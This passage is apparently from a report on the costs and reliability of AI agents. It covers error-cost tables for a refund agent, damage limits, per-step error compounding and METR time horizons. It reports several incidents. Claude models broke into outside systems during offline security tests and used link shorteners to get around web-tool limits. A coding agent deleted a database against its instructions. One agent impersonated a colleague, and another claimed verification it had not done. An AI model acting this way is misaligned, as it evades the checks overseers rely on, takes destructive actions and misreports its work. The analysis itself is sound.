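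Late discovery also makes the cleanup larger, because someone has to search for other errors of the same kind. Anthropic had to do this after a more serious set of incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, including evidence of a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found nothing else as severe.

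Few companies will search on that scale, but the shop would face a smaller version of the same job. If an employee discovers in October that the agent has been misreading gift-card orders since July, somebody has to check every gift-card refund from those months. The shop pays for that search even if it turns up only three more mistakes. If the shop keeps good records of what the agent did and audits a few refunds each week, it will have less to search.

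### What cleanup takes in programmers' time

Researchers have measured repair labour most carefully in programming, where a reviewer can say exactly what is wrong with a piece of work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave 18 tasks from open-source software projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's proposed changes and found that none was ready to use. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one (METR, *Research Update*, 2025).

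Those 42 minutes count as a repair cost here because the reviewers found the problems before anyone used the code. At $80 an hour, each repair would cost $56. Although all 15 changes needed work, an agent like this could still save money on a task that would take a programmer several hours. The 42-minute figure is an estimate from a small sample, though, and nobody timed the repairs.

In a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the reviewers were four maintainers who decide what goes into three well-known projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main analysis covered those that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted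 years earlier and approved only 68% of them, so some of the rejections reflect taste or chance. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

The reasons they gave affect how to estimate the cost of errors. Some changes did not fix the problem, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Code that doesn't work may cause trouble within days, while badly written code can do no harm for a year, until someone needs to change it and loses an afternoon. A company that approves code on the tests alone will not anticipate that later cost.

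Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many failures shifted from code that failed the tests to code that passed them but was badly written. A typical failure is therefore less serious but harder to spot, since poor style is less obvious than a failed test. A shop that switches models should re-estimate L as well as the success rate.

METR acknowledges that each model in the study had one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to comments. It thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. Newer models may also do better.

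Other METR studies measured how long programmers took to finish whole tasks with and without AI. That time includes writing instructions, checking and repair, so the comparison shows whether cleanup uses up the time AI saves. With early-2025 models, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. More recent models speed developers up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), although METR no longer trusts the size of the measured effect. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they did not want to do that work without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to define.

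The 2025 figure of 42 minutes is therefore probably too high for agents in late 2026. A company that needs a current figure can time its own repairs for a month, including the time employees spend finding out what went wrong.

### When one error in a thousand makes up half the cost

A month of records will represent ordinary errors fairly well but may contain none of the expensive ones. Suppose most of the shop's errors cost $50, some cost $1,000 and a very few cost $100,000. For example, an agent might enter a $1,000 refund in cents when the payment tool expects dollars, and so refund $100,000.

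| Cost of one error | Share of errors | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 95% | $47.50 |
| $1,000 | 4.9% | $49.00 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | $100.00 |
| All errors | 100% | $196.50 |

The average error costs about $197, close to the $200 assumed so far, and half of that comes from the one error in a thousand that costs $100,000. If the agent works alone with a success rate of 97.2%, 10,000 refunds will contain about 278 errors. The chance that none of them costs $100,000 is 0.999 to the power of 278, or about 76%.

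So about three shops in four would see no such error in their first 10,000 refunds. They would record an average error cost near $97, and a manager who put that figure into the formula correctly would conclude that the agent can work alone at a success rate of 93.5%. At that rate, dropping the review actually costs about $5.20 more per refund than keeping it, or $52,000 over the next 10,000 refunds. There is also a 48% chance of at least one $100,000 error among those refunds.

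Waiting for better data takes too long, because the shop would need about 3,000 errors to have a 95% chance of seeing even one $100,000 error. At a 97.2% success rate, that means roughly 108,000 unsupervised refunds.

While the reviewer is still there, someone can write down what each error the reviewer catches would have cost the shop if it had gone out. That would give the shop about 220 cost estimates from 10,000 refunds, without incurring those losses. The errors that the reviewer misses may be of a different kind, so this helps only in part.

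The shop has to estimate the largest losses from what the agent could do, by listing the worst actions its access allows, pricing each one, and guessing how often it might happen. The guess will be rough. If the $100,000 error made up one error in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000, the threshold would be about 96%, and if it made up one in 500, about 98%. Both are much closer to the truth than the 93.5% that comes from leaving the rare error out.

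The list has to cover everything the agent can access, including things it has no reason to use. PocketOS's agent did not need to delete anything to do its job. The shop's agent might be able to export the customer list or change prices.

Incorrect charges and refunds are the most common type of safety violation in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which scores 15 agents on two benchmarks. The newest models commit fewer violations overall, but the researchers say severe failures can rule out deployment even if they are rare.

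### Limiting the damage an agent can do

The shop can also make the $100,000 error impossible. If the payment system rejects any refund above $1,000, an error that would have cost $100,000 costs $1,000 instead. The average error cost falls to $97.50 and the threshold to 93.5%. The manager reached the same threshold by overlooking the rare error, but with the refund limit in place it is correct.

| Limit on damage | Average error cost | Success rate needed to drop review |
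|---|---|---|
| None | $196.50 | 97.2% |
| No error costs more than $1,000 | $97.50 | 93.5% |
| No error costs more than $500 | $72.50 | 90.5% |
| Same $500 limit, and the shop reverses half of all errors for $20 each | $46.25 | 81.0% |

Limits like these cost money because a person has to handle the genuine refunds that exceed them. If one refund in a hundred is above $1,000 and an employee handles it for $24, the limit costs at most 24 cents per refund on average. With an unsupervised agent at 97.2%, it saves about $2.75, a better return than most improvements to the agent itself would bring.

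A limit on each payment doesn't stop repeated errors, though. An agent that sends a mistaken $50 refund 2,000 times has also lost $100,000, so the shop needs a limit on the daily total as well. Neither limit prevents errors that involve no payment, such as emailing one customer's address and order history to another.

Narrow permissions limit that kind of harm by keeping the agent away from whatever it does not need. PocketOS had created its token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete a database. Crane blames Railway for giving tokens such wide powers without warning. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but admits that it was not obvious which kind to choose and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. The shop might give its agent a payment key that can only refund an existing order, up to the amount paid and to the card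 used. The agent could still refund the wrong order, but it could not send money to a stranger.

Staging lets an agent make its mistakes on a copy of the live system. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but that did not help because the token it found also worked on the live system. If an agent can reach live data from staging, its errors there can cost as much as errors on the live system.

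Backups and delayed deletion reduce the damage from an error after it happens. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deletions sent directly by software, as the agent's was, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to those deletions too. A delay helps only if someone notices the error in time. PocketOS noticed almost immediately, so with the delay it would have lost very little. Letting people withdraw a tip within 48 hours on the Philadelphia site would not have helped with an error that took 81 days to reach the police. The shop could hold each refund for a day, but unless a customer, an employee or another program checks the refund during that day, the delay only makes customers wait.

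Crane also asks for backups stored separately from the data, published recovery times, and a confirmation step for destructive commands that an agent cannot complete by itself. The confirmation step requires a person for a handful of actions. It adds little work, since most refund agents should never need to delete a database.

Written instructions are a much weaker protection. PocketOS had told its agent not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them, and the agent ran one anyway. Instructions may well make an error less likely, and so raise the success rate, but they do not make the error any cheaper. According to Fortune, Anthropic attributed most of its October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task. Anthropic reports that in some cases the model used link-shortening services to get past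 limits on its own web tool. The shop should count a limit as lowering L only if the payment system enforces it whatever the agent does.

### Who pays for the error

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, while many users on X blamed PocketOS itself for giving an agent such important work, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The rental firms and their customers had already borne part of the loss. Whether any of them could recover it would depend on contracts and the law where they operate, but the total error cost is the same whoever pays.

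Responsibility can be just as unclear inside one organisation. James Cook, a consultant at IBM, describes an agent that explains the parental leave policy to an employee, works out how much leave they can take, suggests a plan and files the request. Aquino reports him saying that the company needs to decide in advance whether human resources, IT, compliance or the process owner is responsible for the agent's mistakes. For the refund agent, a sensible rule is to charge the cost of errors to the budget of whoever decides to drop the review. If customer service saves the $4 and the accounts department does the cleanup, customer service will want to drop the review too soon.

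Insurance can spread a rare loss over many refunds, but it doesn't remove the loss. At a success rate of 97.2%, the $100,000 errors cost an unsupervised shop an average of about $2.78 per refund, and an insurer would have to charge more than that to stay in business. If a reviewer caught four errors in five, the average would fall to about 56 cents per refund. If the premium reflects this difference, the shop still has a sound financial reason to keep its reviewer. If the premium is the same with or without review, the shop will treat its cost per error as $97, stop reviewing once the success rate reaches 93.5%, and leave the insurer to cover the losses.

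## How errors at single steps add up over a long run

The success rate in the shop's calculation is for whole runs, but an agent makes its mistakes at individual steps. A simple refund might take 10 steps, while a dispute that involves a courier, a bank and several earlier emails might take 50. An agent that is equally reliable at every step will fail more often on the dispute, because it has more chances to make a mistake.

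### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *s*, and a single wrong step ruins the run. The chance that it gets the first two steps right is s × s, and the chance that it gets all *n* steps right is

p = s^n

At 99% per step, a ten-step refund succeeds about 90% of the time, but a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
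|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The shop knows the success rate it wants, p, and has to work out how reliable each of the n steps must be, s. Solving the formula for s gives s = p^(1/n). The shop can drop its reviewer if the success rate is above 97.2%, so each step of a ten-step refund must be at least 99.72% reliable. If the run has 50 steps and an error costs the same, each step must be at least 99.94% reliable.

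| What the shop wants | Success rate needed | Each of 10 steps | Each of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewed agent that costs less than a person | 66% | 95.9% | 99.2% |
| An unsupervised agent that costs less than a person | 88.5% | 98.8% | 99.76% |
| An agent that no longer needs its reviewer | 97.2% | 99.72% | 99.94% |

When failures are rare, the tolerable error rate per step is roughly the tolerable failure rate per run divided by the number of steps. The shop can tolerate failures in 2.8% of runs, so in ten-step runs the agent can make an error at 0.28% of steps, or about one in 350. In 50-step runs, it can make an error at about one step in 1,800.

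The formula also gives the longest run, n, that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate, p. This is n = ln(p) / ln(s), where s is the agent's reliability per step. An agent that is 99% reliable per step succeeds on about half of 69-step jobs, but its success rate stays above 97.2% for only two steps. At 99.9% per step, it stays above 97.2% for 28 steps, and at 99.99%, for 283. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship to argue that a gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a short test can greatly extend the jobs a model can finish.

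### What the formula assumes

The power law assumes that steps fail independently, that every step is necessary and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real runs break all three assumptions, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

A mistake at one step can make later mistakes more likely, so steps are not always independent. A refund agent that opens the wrong order at step two, for example, will probably also get the amount wrong at step five. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the figure to multiply is the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. One minus that figure is the hazard rate, the chance that a run goes wrong at the next step if it hasn't gone wrong yet. The power law describes a run whose hazard rate is constant.

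People often use the average accuracy of all steps instead, which can make an agent look worse than it is. Imagine 1,000 runs of ten steps each, with 100 wrong steps among the 10,000. Average accuracy is 99%, so the power law predicts about 904 faultless runs. But if each run that goes wrong has five wrong steps, only 20 runs go wrong and 980 are faultless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports the same pattern in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores. For both models tested, multiplying average step accuracies gave too low an estimate beyond the first few steps.

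As for the second assumption, many steps don't matter much. An agent might read the refund policy twice or open a page it doesn't need, and a mistake there does no harm. A high step count can also be a result of errors rather than their cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into a run of 80. The shop should therefore count the steps that a correct run needs.

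Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside its own records. Under the power law, all 98 would count as chances of failure, even though most came after the run had already failed.

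### What repair changes

To allow for repair, treat the work as either sound or faulty. At each step, sound work becomes faulty with probability 0.01, and the agent repairs faulty work with probability 0.2. If *x* is the chance that the work is sound now, the chance that it is sound after the next step is

0.99x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.79x

A run that starts sound has a 99% chance of being sound after one step, 95.7% after ten and 95.2% after 100. Without repair, that chance would be 37% after 100 steps.

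The success rate levels off because the agent repairs errors about as often as it makes them. On average, it works for 100 steps before making an error and then takes five steps to repair it, so the work is faulty for five steps in every 105. In this model, a job of 1,000 steps is about as likely to end with correct work as one of 100.

However, 95.2% is still too low for the shop to drop its reviewer. For a long run to stay above 97.2%, the agent's chance of repairing an error at each step must be at least 35 times its chance of making one. If it makes errors at 1% of steps, it needs a repair chance of 35%. Halving the chance of an error helps exactly as much as doubling the chance of repair, and either would raise the success rate from 95.2% to 97.6%.

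Some errors do permanent damage before the agent notices them. Wang and colleagues therefore add a third state, for work that has failed beyond recovery. Suppose that faulty work in the example also has a 2% chance per step of causing permanent damage, such as a payment to a stranger. About one error in 11 then becomes permanent. The work is sound in 88% of runs after 100 steps, but in only 40% after 1,000 steps. The length of the run matters again, though much less than it would without repair.

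*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) extends the power law to an agent with a checker that tries to repair errors at each step, and finds that the checker lowers reliability if it spoils more correct steps than it fixes wrong ones. This can easily happen when 99 of every 100 steps are correct.

### How often agents repair their own errors

The repair chance of 0.2 was made up, but researchers have measured how often agents correct themselves. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs. Agents using desktop software repaired 54.8% of their errors without help, and half of those repairs took no more than two steps. A GPT-5 agent using websites repaired 32.8%. Two language models drafted the error labels, and the researchers checked every one.

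Newer models repaired more of their errors on the desktop tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.9%, and the gap was about as large on tasks where both made errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) describes an experiment in which the small model Qwen3-8B later corrected only about 19% of its wrong steps.

In the two-state model, the agent eventually repairs every error, but the agents that Duan and colleagues studied often repaired an error quickly or not at all before the run ended. Suppose an agent makes an error at 1% of steps and never repairs 45% of those errors. Its chance of making a lasting error is then about 0.45% per step, and about 64% of 100-step runs will have no lasting error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's repair rate, the figure is 71%. Both estimates are far above the 37% from the power law and well below the 95% from the two-state model. They may be slightly too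 low, because an agent has little time to repair an error made near the end of a run.

Repairing only some of the errors in a run did not seem to help. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired some and 21% of those in which they repaired none. This supports the power law's premise that one unrepaired error can ruin a run, although easier tasks may also produce errors that are easier to repair.

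Whether an agent recovers from a mistake also depends on the feedback its tools return. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs by models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. People labelled where each run first went wrong. Agents still solved the task in 72% of the software repair runs that contained a mistake, but in only 19% of such runs on command-line tasks.

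The software agents overlooked most of their mistakes, but a failing test often revealed the problem and a passing test confirmed the fix. The command-line agents usually noticed that something was wrong but got less clear feedback on how to fix it. A refund agent may get even less help, since a payment system will process a refund even if it is for the wrong order.

An agent that gets a warning still has to act on it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed runs by coding agents that used seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Visible signs of error were about equally common in both groups, but agents responded to at least one sign before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. The agent corrected at least one error in 71% of the successful runs.

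### How one error leads to the next

Rahman and colleagues also found that an agent is more likely to make a mistake just after making one. In software repair, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

We can use these figures to compare three ways of predicting success over a run of average length. The first multiplies the average step accuracy by itself for each step in the run. The second does the same with the chance that a step is right after a correct one, and the third also counts runs that succeed despite a mistake.

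| | Software repair | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 28 | 33 |
| Success predicted from average step accuracy | 25% | 2% |
| Runs predicted to contain no mistake | 43% | 17% |
| Predicted success, including runs that recover | 84% | 32% |

These are rough calculations, and the true success rates will be lower than those in the last row, because more than two in five failed runs had no single decisive mistake. But in software repair the predicted success rate rises from 25% to 84% without any change in the agent. A company that quotes a step accuracy should therefore say how it treats steps that follow an error, and whether an error counts if the agent recovers.

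One run in the study by Zhao and colleagues shows how a single error can spread. An agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. Nearly all the steps that followed were competent, but because of that assumption the agent built every page in the wrong folder. The first warning came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not in a repository.

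Errors that decide the outcome tend to come early. In the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the median run had 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. The first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16. A company that reviews only the finished work may not find the error until many steps after it occurred, which is one argument for checking the work during the run.

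Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents working on questions and programming tasks. In the median run, the original fault occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported that it had verified them.

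The agents or their tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually chose a different next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. This is weak evidence of how often agents recover in general, because the sample included only failed runs, and a team that fixed its error would probably have succeeded.

A Claude model annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well its labels agree with people's. They did compare 88 of the runs with existing human labels of the decisive mistake, and in 59% of them the model placed the start of the error within one step of the human label. This is only a partial check, because the start of an error and the decisive mistake are not quite the same thing. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so the 18% and 72% may not hold for current agents.

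### Whether agents get worse as a run goes on

An agent might also become less reliable as it works, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 steps, such as keeping track of account balances. In the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of the run to 0.44 in the last. If an agent's step reliability was measured in short tests, a decline like this would make the power law overestimate its reliability over a long run.

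The law nevertheless described the general shape of the results better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it did badly in some of the others. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, discovering each link by inspecting the one before it. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two and four links and 87% of the time on chains of eight. The power law predicts from the 87% figure that the model would succeed on 76% of chains of 16, but it succeeded on 13%.

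When Mittal gave models a shorter record of their earlier work, as companies sometimes do to save money, success fell faster as the number of steps grew. The absolute figures are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would perform, because the study used open models such as Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 and small commercial ones such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. A step accuracy of 0.58 would be too low for any agent handling refunds.

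An agent's average performance may fall during a run because the agent is losing track or because later steps build on its earlier errors, and the average doesn't show which. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations with a very simple task. They gave a model a list that paired words with numbers, and at each turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

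The researchers then rewrote the earlier part of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong. The more wrong answers a model saw in its own earlier turns, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long error-free conversations almost perfectly, but they too got worse when the conversation contained mistakes. Because the researchers planted the errors, harder tasks cannot explain the difference.

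The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. A separate test measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 added 2,176, which under the power law requires about 99.99% reliability per step. The strongest current models also reason before they act, so they are probably less prone to repeating their own mistakes in this way. But an earlier error can still make later steps wrong. If an agent looks up the wrong customer's order, for example, reasoning carefully about that order won't give it the right refund.

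Comparisons of short and long tasks give mixed results. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks and reports that success fell faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Independent errors would give a success rate of 33% on tasks about four times as long, but the actual rate was 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo, on tasks about twice as long as the short ones, the predicted rate was 28.6% and the actual rate was 12.1%.

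The strongest models in the same study did not follow this pattern. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the short tasks, which predicts about 74% on tasks four times as long, but it achieved 84.8%. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 matched or slightly exceeded their predicted rates. The test is rough because Khanal and colleagues grouped tasks by how long they take a person. Some document tasks that take a person most of an hour need only four to eight actions from an agent.

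Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *APIFlow-Bench* on 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They built chains of up to 20 linked jobs, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading, and also tested each job separately. Multiplying the success rates of the separate jobs predicted 41% success on the 20-job chains. The models achieved 74%, excluding two sets of chains that every model failed at many lengths.

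The power law underestimated success here, partly because of the scoring. To pass a long chain, an agent had to get the last job right, along with any earlier results that later checks depended on, but not every intermediate job. Wan and colleagues also think that success within a chain is strongly correlated, so an agent that handles the early jobs tends to handle the later ones. If so, a chain contains fewer separate risks than jobs.

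### When the power law is too kind and when it is too harsh

The power law is most useful for setting a target before a company has any long runs to measure. Under this law, an agent that is 99% reliable per step is far from ready to handle 50-step disputes alone, unless it can repair most of its errors. A good result on short tasks therefore guarantees little about long ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks and lists whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs as an open question.

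The law probably predicts too low a success rate for an agent that gets prompt, clear feedback and can undo its mistakes, as in programming with good tests. The prediction is also too low if the step accuracy counts steps that are wrong only because of an earlier error, or if many steps don't affect the result.

The law is likely to overestimate an agent's chance of success if the step accuracy comes from short tests and the later steps of a real job are harder, or if the agent's accuracy falls during a run. Silent errors and irreversible actions, both of which a refund agent faces, do not by themselves make the estimate too high, because the law already assumes that no error gets repaired. But they remove the main reason to expect an agent to do better than the law predicts, which is that it might repair its errors.

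None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer errors per step and repair more of them. The step accuracies and repair rates measured on older models are therefore poor estimates for current ones. The need for feedback is more likely to last, because even a very capable agent cannot correct an error if nothing it sees shows that the result is wrong.

Suppose the shop's agent has succeeded on 99% of ten-step refunds and the manager wants it to handle 50-step disputes as well. If a dispute is like five refunds in a row, the power law predicts a success rate of 0.99^5, or about 95.1%. At the same prices, a dispute would cost about $10.80 with an unsupervised agent and $7.74 with a reviewed one. The shop should start with a reviewer on disputes, even though the agent no longer needs one for refunds, and use the reviewed cases to measure the success rate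 on disputes directly.

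## Estimating success from the length of a task

To use the power law, a company needs to know how many steps a job takes, which it rarely knows before an agent has done the job. But it usually knows how long the job takes a person, and METR measures agents on that scale. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate. T50, the figure METR is best known for, is the horizon for a 50% success rate. T99, the horizon for a 99% success rate, is closer to the standard required for unsupervised work.

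### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and scores the results with a program. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid measurement, so METR used an expert's figure instead. Each agent attempts every task six times.

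METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. On this curve, the odds of success (the number of successes for each failure) grow by the same factor every time the length of the task halves. The success rate on a task of length *t* is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. That ratio corresponds to a slope of about 0.6 in METR's units, which makes b about 0.87, and each halving of the task then multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

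For an agent with a T50 of 16 hours, a half-hour task is five halvings below the T50, so the odds of success are about 20 to 1, or a success rate of about 95%.

A T50 of 16 hours measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent can work by itself. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand half-hour refunds as a half-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 500-hour task. The people METR times are new to each project, so a job that takes the shop's experienced employee half an hour may count as a longer task on METR's scale.

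### Ord's half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. This is the power law with minutes in place of steps, and T50 becomes a half-life, like that of a radioactive material:

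p = 0.5^(t / T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The horizon for any other success rate *p* is T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5). T80 is therefore about a third of T50, T90 about a seventh and T99 about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten.

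Ord judged by eye that this curve fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve, although it has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He called for a formal test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a T50 of 59 minutes and a T80 of 15 minutes, so its T80 was about a quarter of its T50. The half-life model predicts about a third, and Ord thought noise in the data could explain the difference.

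*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found similar agreement on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. It fitted both kinds of curve to models' results, and the two kinds ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of comparable size. It also warns against reading such horizons as measurements of a mechanism, since they depend on the choice of tasks and human baseline.

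Ord tentatively took the fit as a sign that the power law's assumptions roughly hold for long tasks and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting their errors. Ord also suggested that the slower decline could come from combining people of different ability, which would produce this effect even if each person's success rate followed a constant hazard.

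### A hazard that falls with length

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton tested the constant hazard by fitting a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds one number to Ord's formula, the shape *k*:

p = 0.5^((t / T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's half-life. When k is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

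Hamilton found shape values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published that February, Ord accepted that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. He was persuaded because the shape value was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since adding an adjustable number to a curve always improves its fit.

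For an agent with a T50 of 16 hours, a shape of 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on a 64-hour task from 6% to 20%. But it also lowers the prediction for a half-hour task from 97.9% to 91.7%, which is bad news for a company that wants the agent to be dependable on short tasks.

The estimates for single models are noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent T50 but only an average T80, which should have given it a low shape parameter, closer to the human one. But its estimated shape parameter was ordinary, which puzzled Ord, who suspected there was too little data.

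### Three estimates of the same 99% horizon

The next table compares the three curves for an agent with a T50 of 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR thinks its current tasks can measure reliably. The 97.2% row uses the success rate at which the shop can drop its reviewer.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
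| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 14 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 97.2% | 39 minutes | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |

At 80%, the longest estimate is about twice the shortest. At 99%, it is about 17 times the shortest.

Suppose the shop's $20 refund takes an employee half an hour at $40 an hour, and that refunds are as hard for the agent as METR's half-hour tasks. The constant-hazard curve gives a success rate of 97.9%, and dropping the review would save 92 cents per refund. The logistic gives 95.3%, and dropping it would cost $2.83. The Weibull gives 91.7%, and dropping it would cost about $8. All three curves describe the same agent with the same published T50, so the T50 alone isn't enough to determine whether the agent can work alone.

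Hamilton's evidence counts against the constant hazard, the most favourable of the three models for the shop, but does not settle the choice between the logistic and the Weibull. According to Ord, the logistic fitted slightly better overall, but he slightly favoured the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before considering the data. He put the Weibull's T99 at a twentieth of the logistic's, whereas in the table it is about a sixth. The size of the gap depends on the fitted values. For example, a Weibull with a shape of 0.7 would match METR's logistic at both T50 and T80 but give a T99 of little more than two minutes, compared with the logistic's five.

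Neither curve is very reliable this far from the 50% point. With the human shape parameter of 0.37, people with a T50 of 16 hours would have a T99 of 0.6 seconds, less time than it takes to read the instructions. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

METR does not publish a T99. It says an accurate one would need many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to get reliable human times for. The result would also be more sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program that rejects correct answers, a perfect agent will appear to be 99% reliable. A fault that hardly changes T50 can therefore determine T99. As a result, researchers know least about T99, even though it is the horizon that matters most for unsupervised work.

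### How the hazard can fall across tasks and rise within them

METR records the length of each task and whether each run succeeded. The falling hazard therefore comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones, rather than an agent's first hour on a task with its second. Those tasks also vary in difficulty, so the falling hazard need not contradict the experiments described earlier, in which some agents became less accurate as a run went on.

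Suppose that, at every length, half of the shop's disputes are plain and half are tangled. For every ten minutes of human work, the agent has a constant 1% chance of going wrong on a plain dispute and a constant 20% chance on a tangled one.

| Length of dispute | Success on plain disputes | Success on tangled disputes | Success on all disputes | Apparent chance of failing in the last ten minutes |
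|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 80% | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| 30 minutes | 97% | 51% | 74% | 8.5% |
| 60 minutes | 94% | 26% | 60% | 5.9% |
| 120 minutes | 89% | 7% | 48% | 2.7% |

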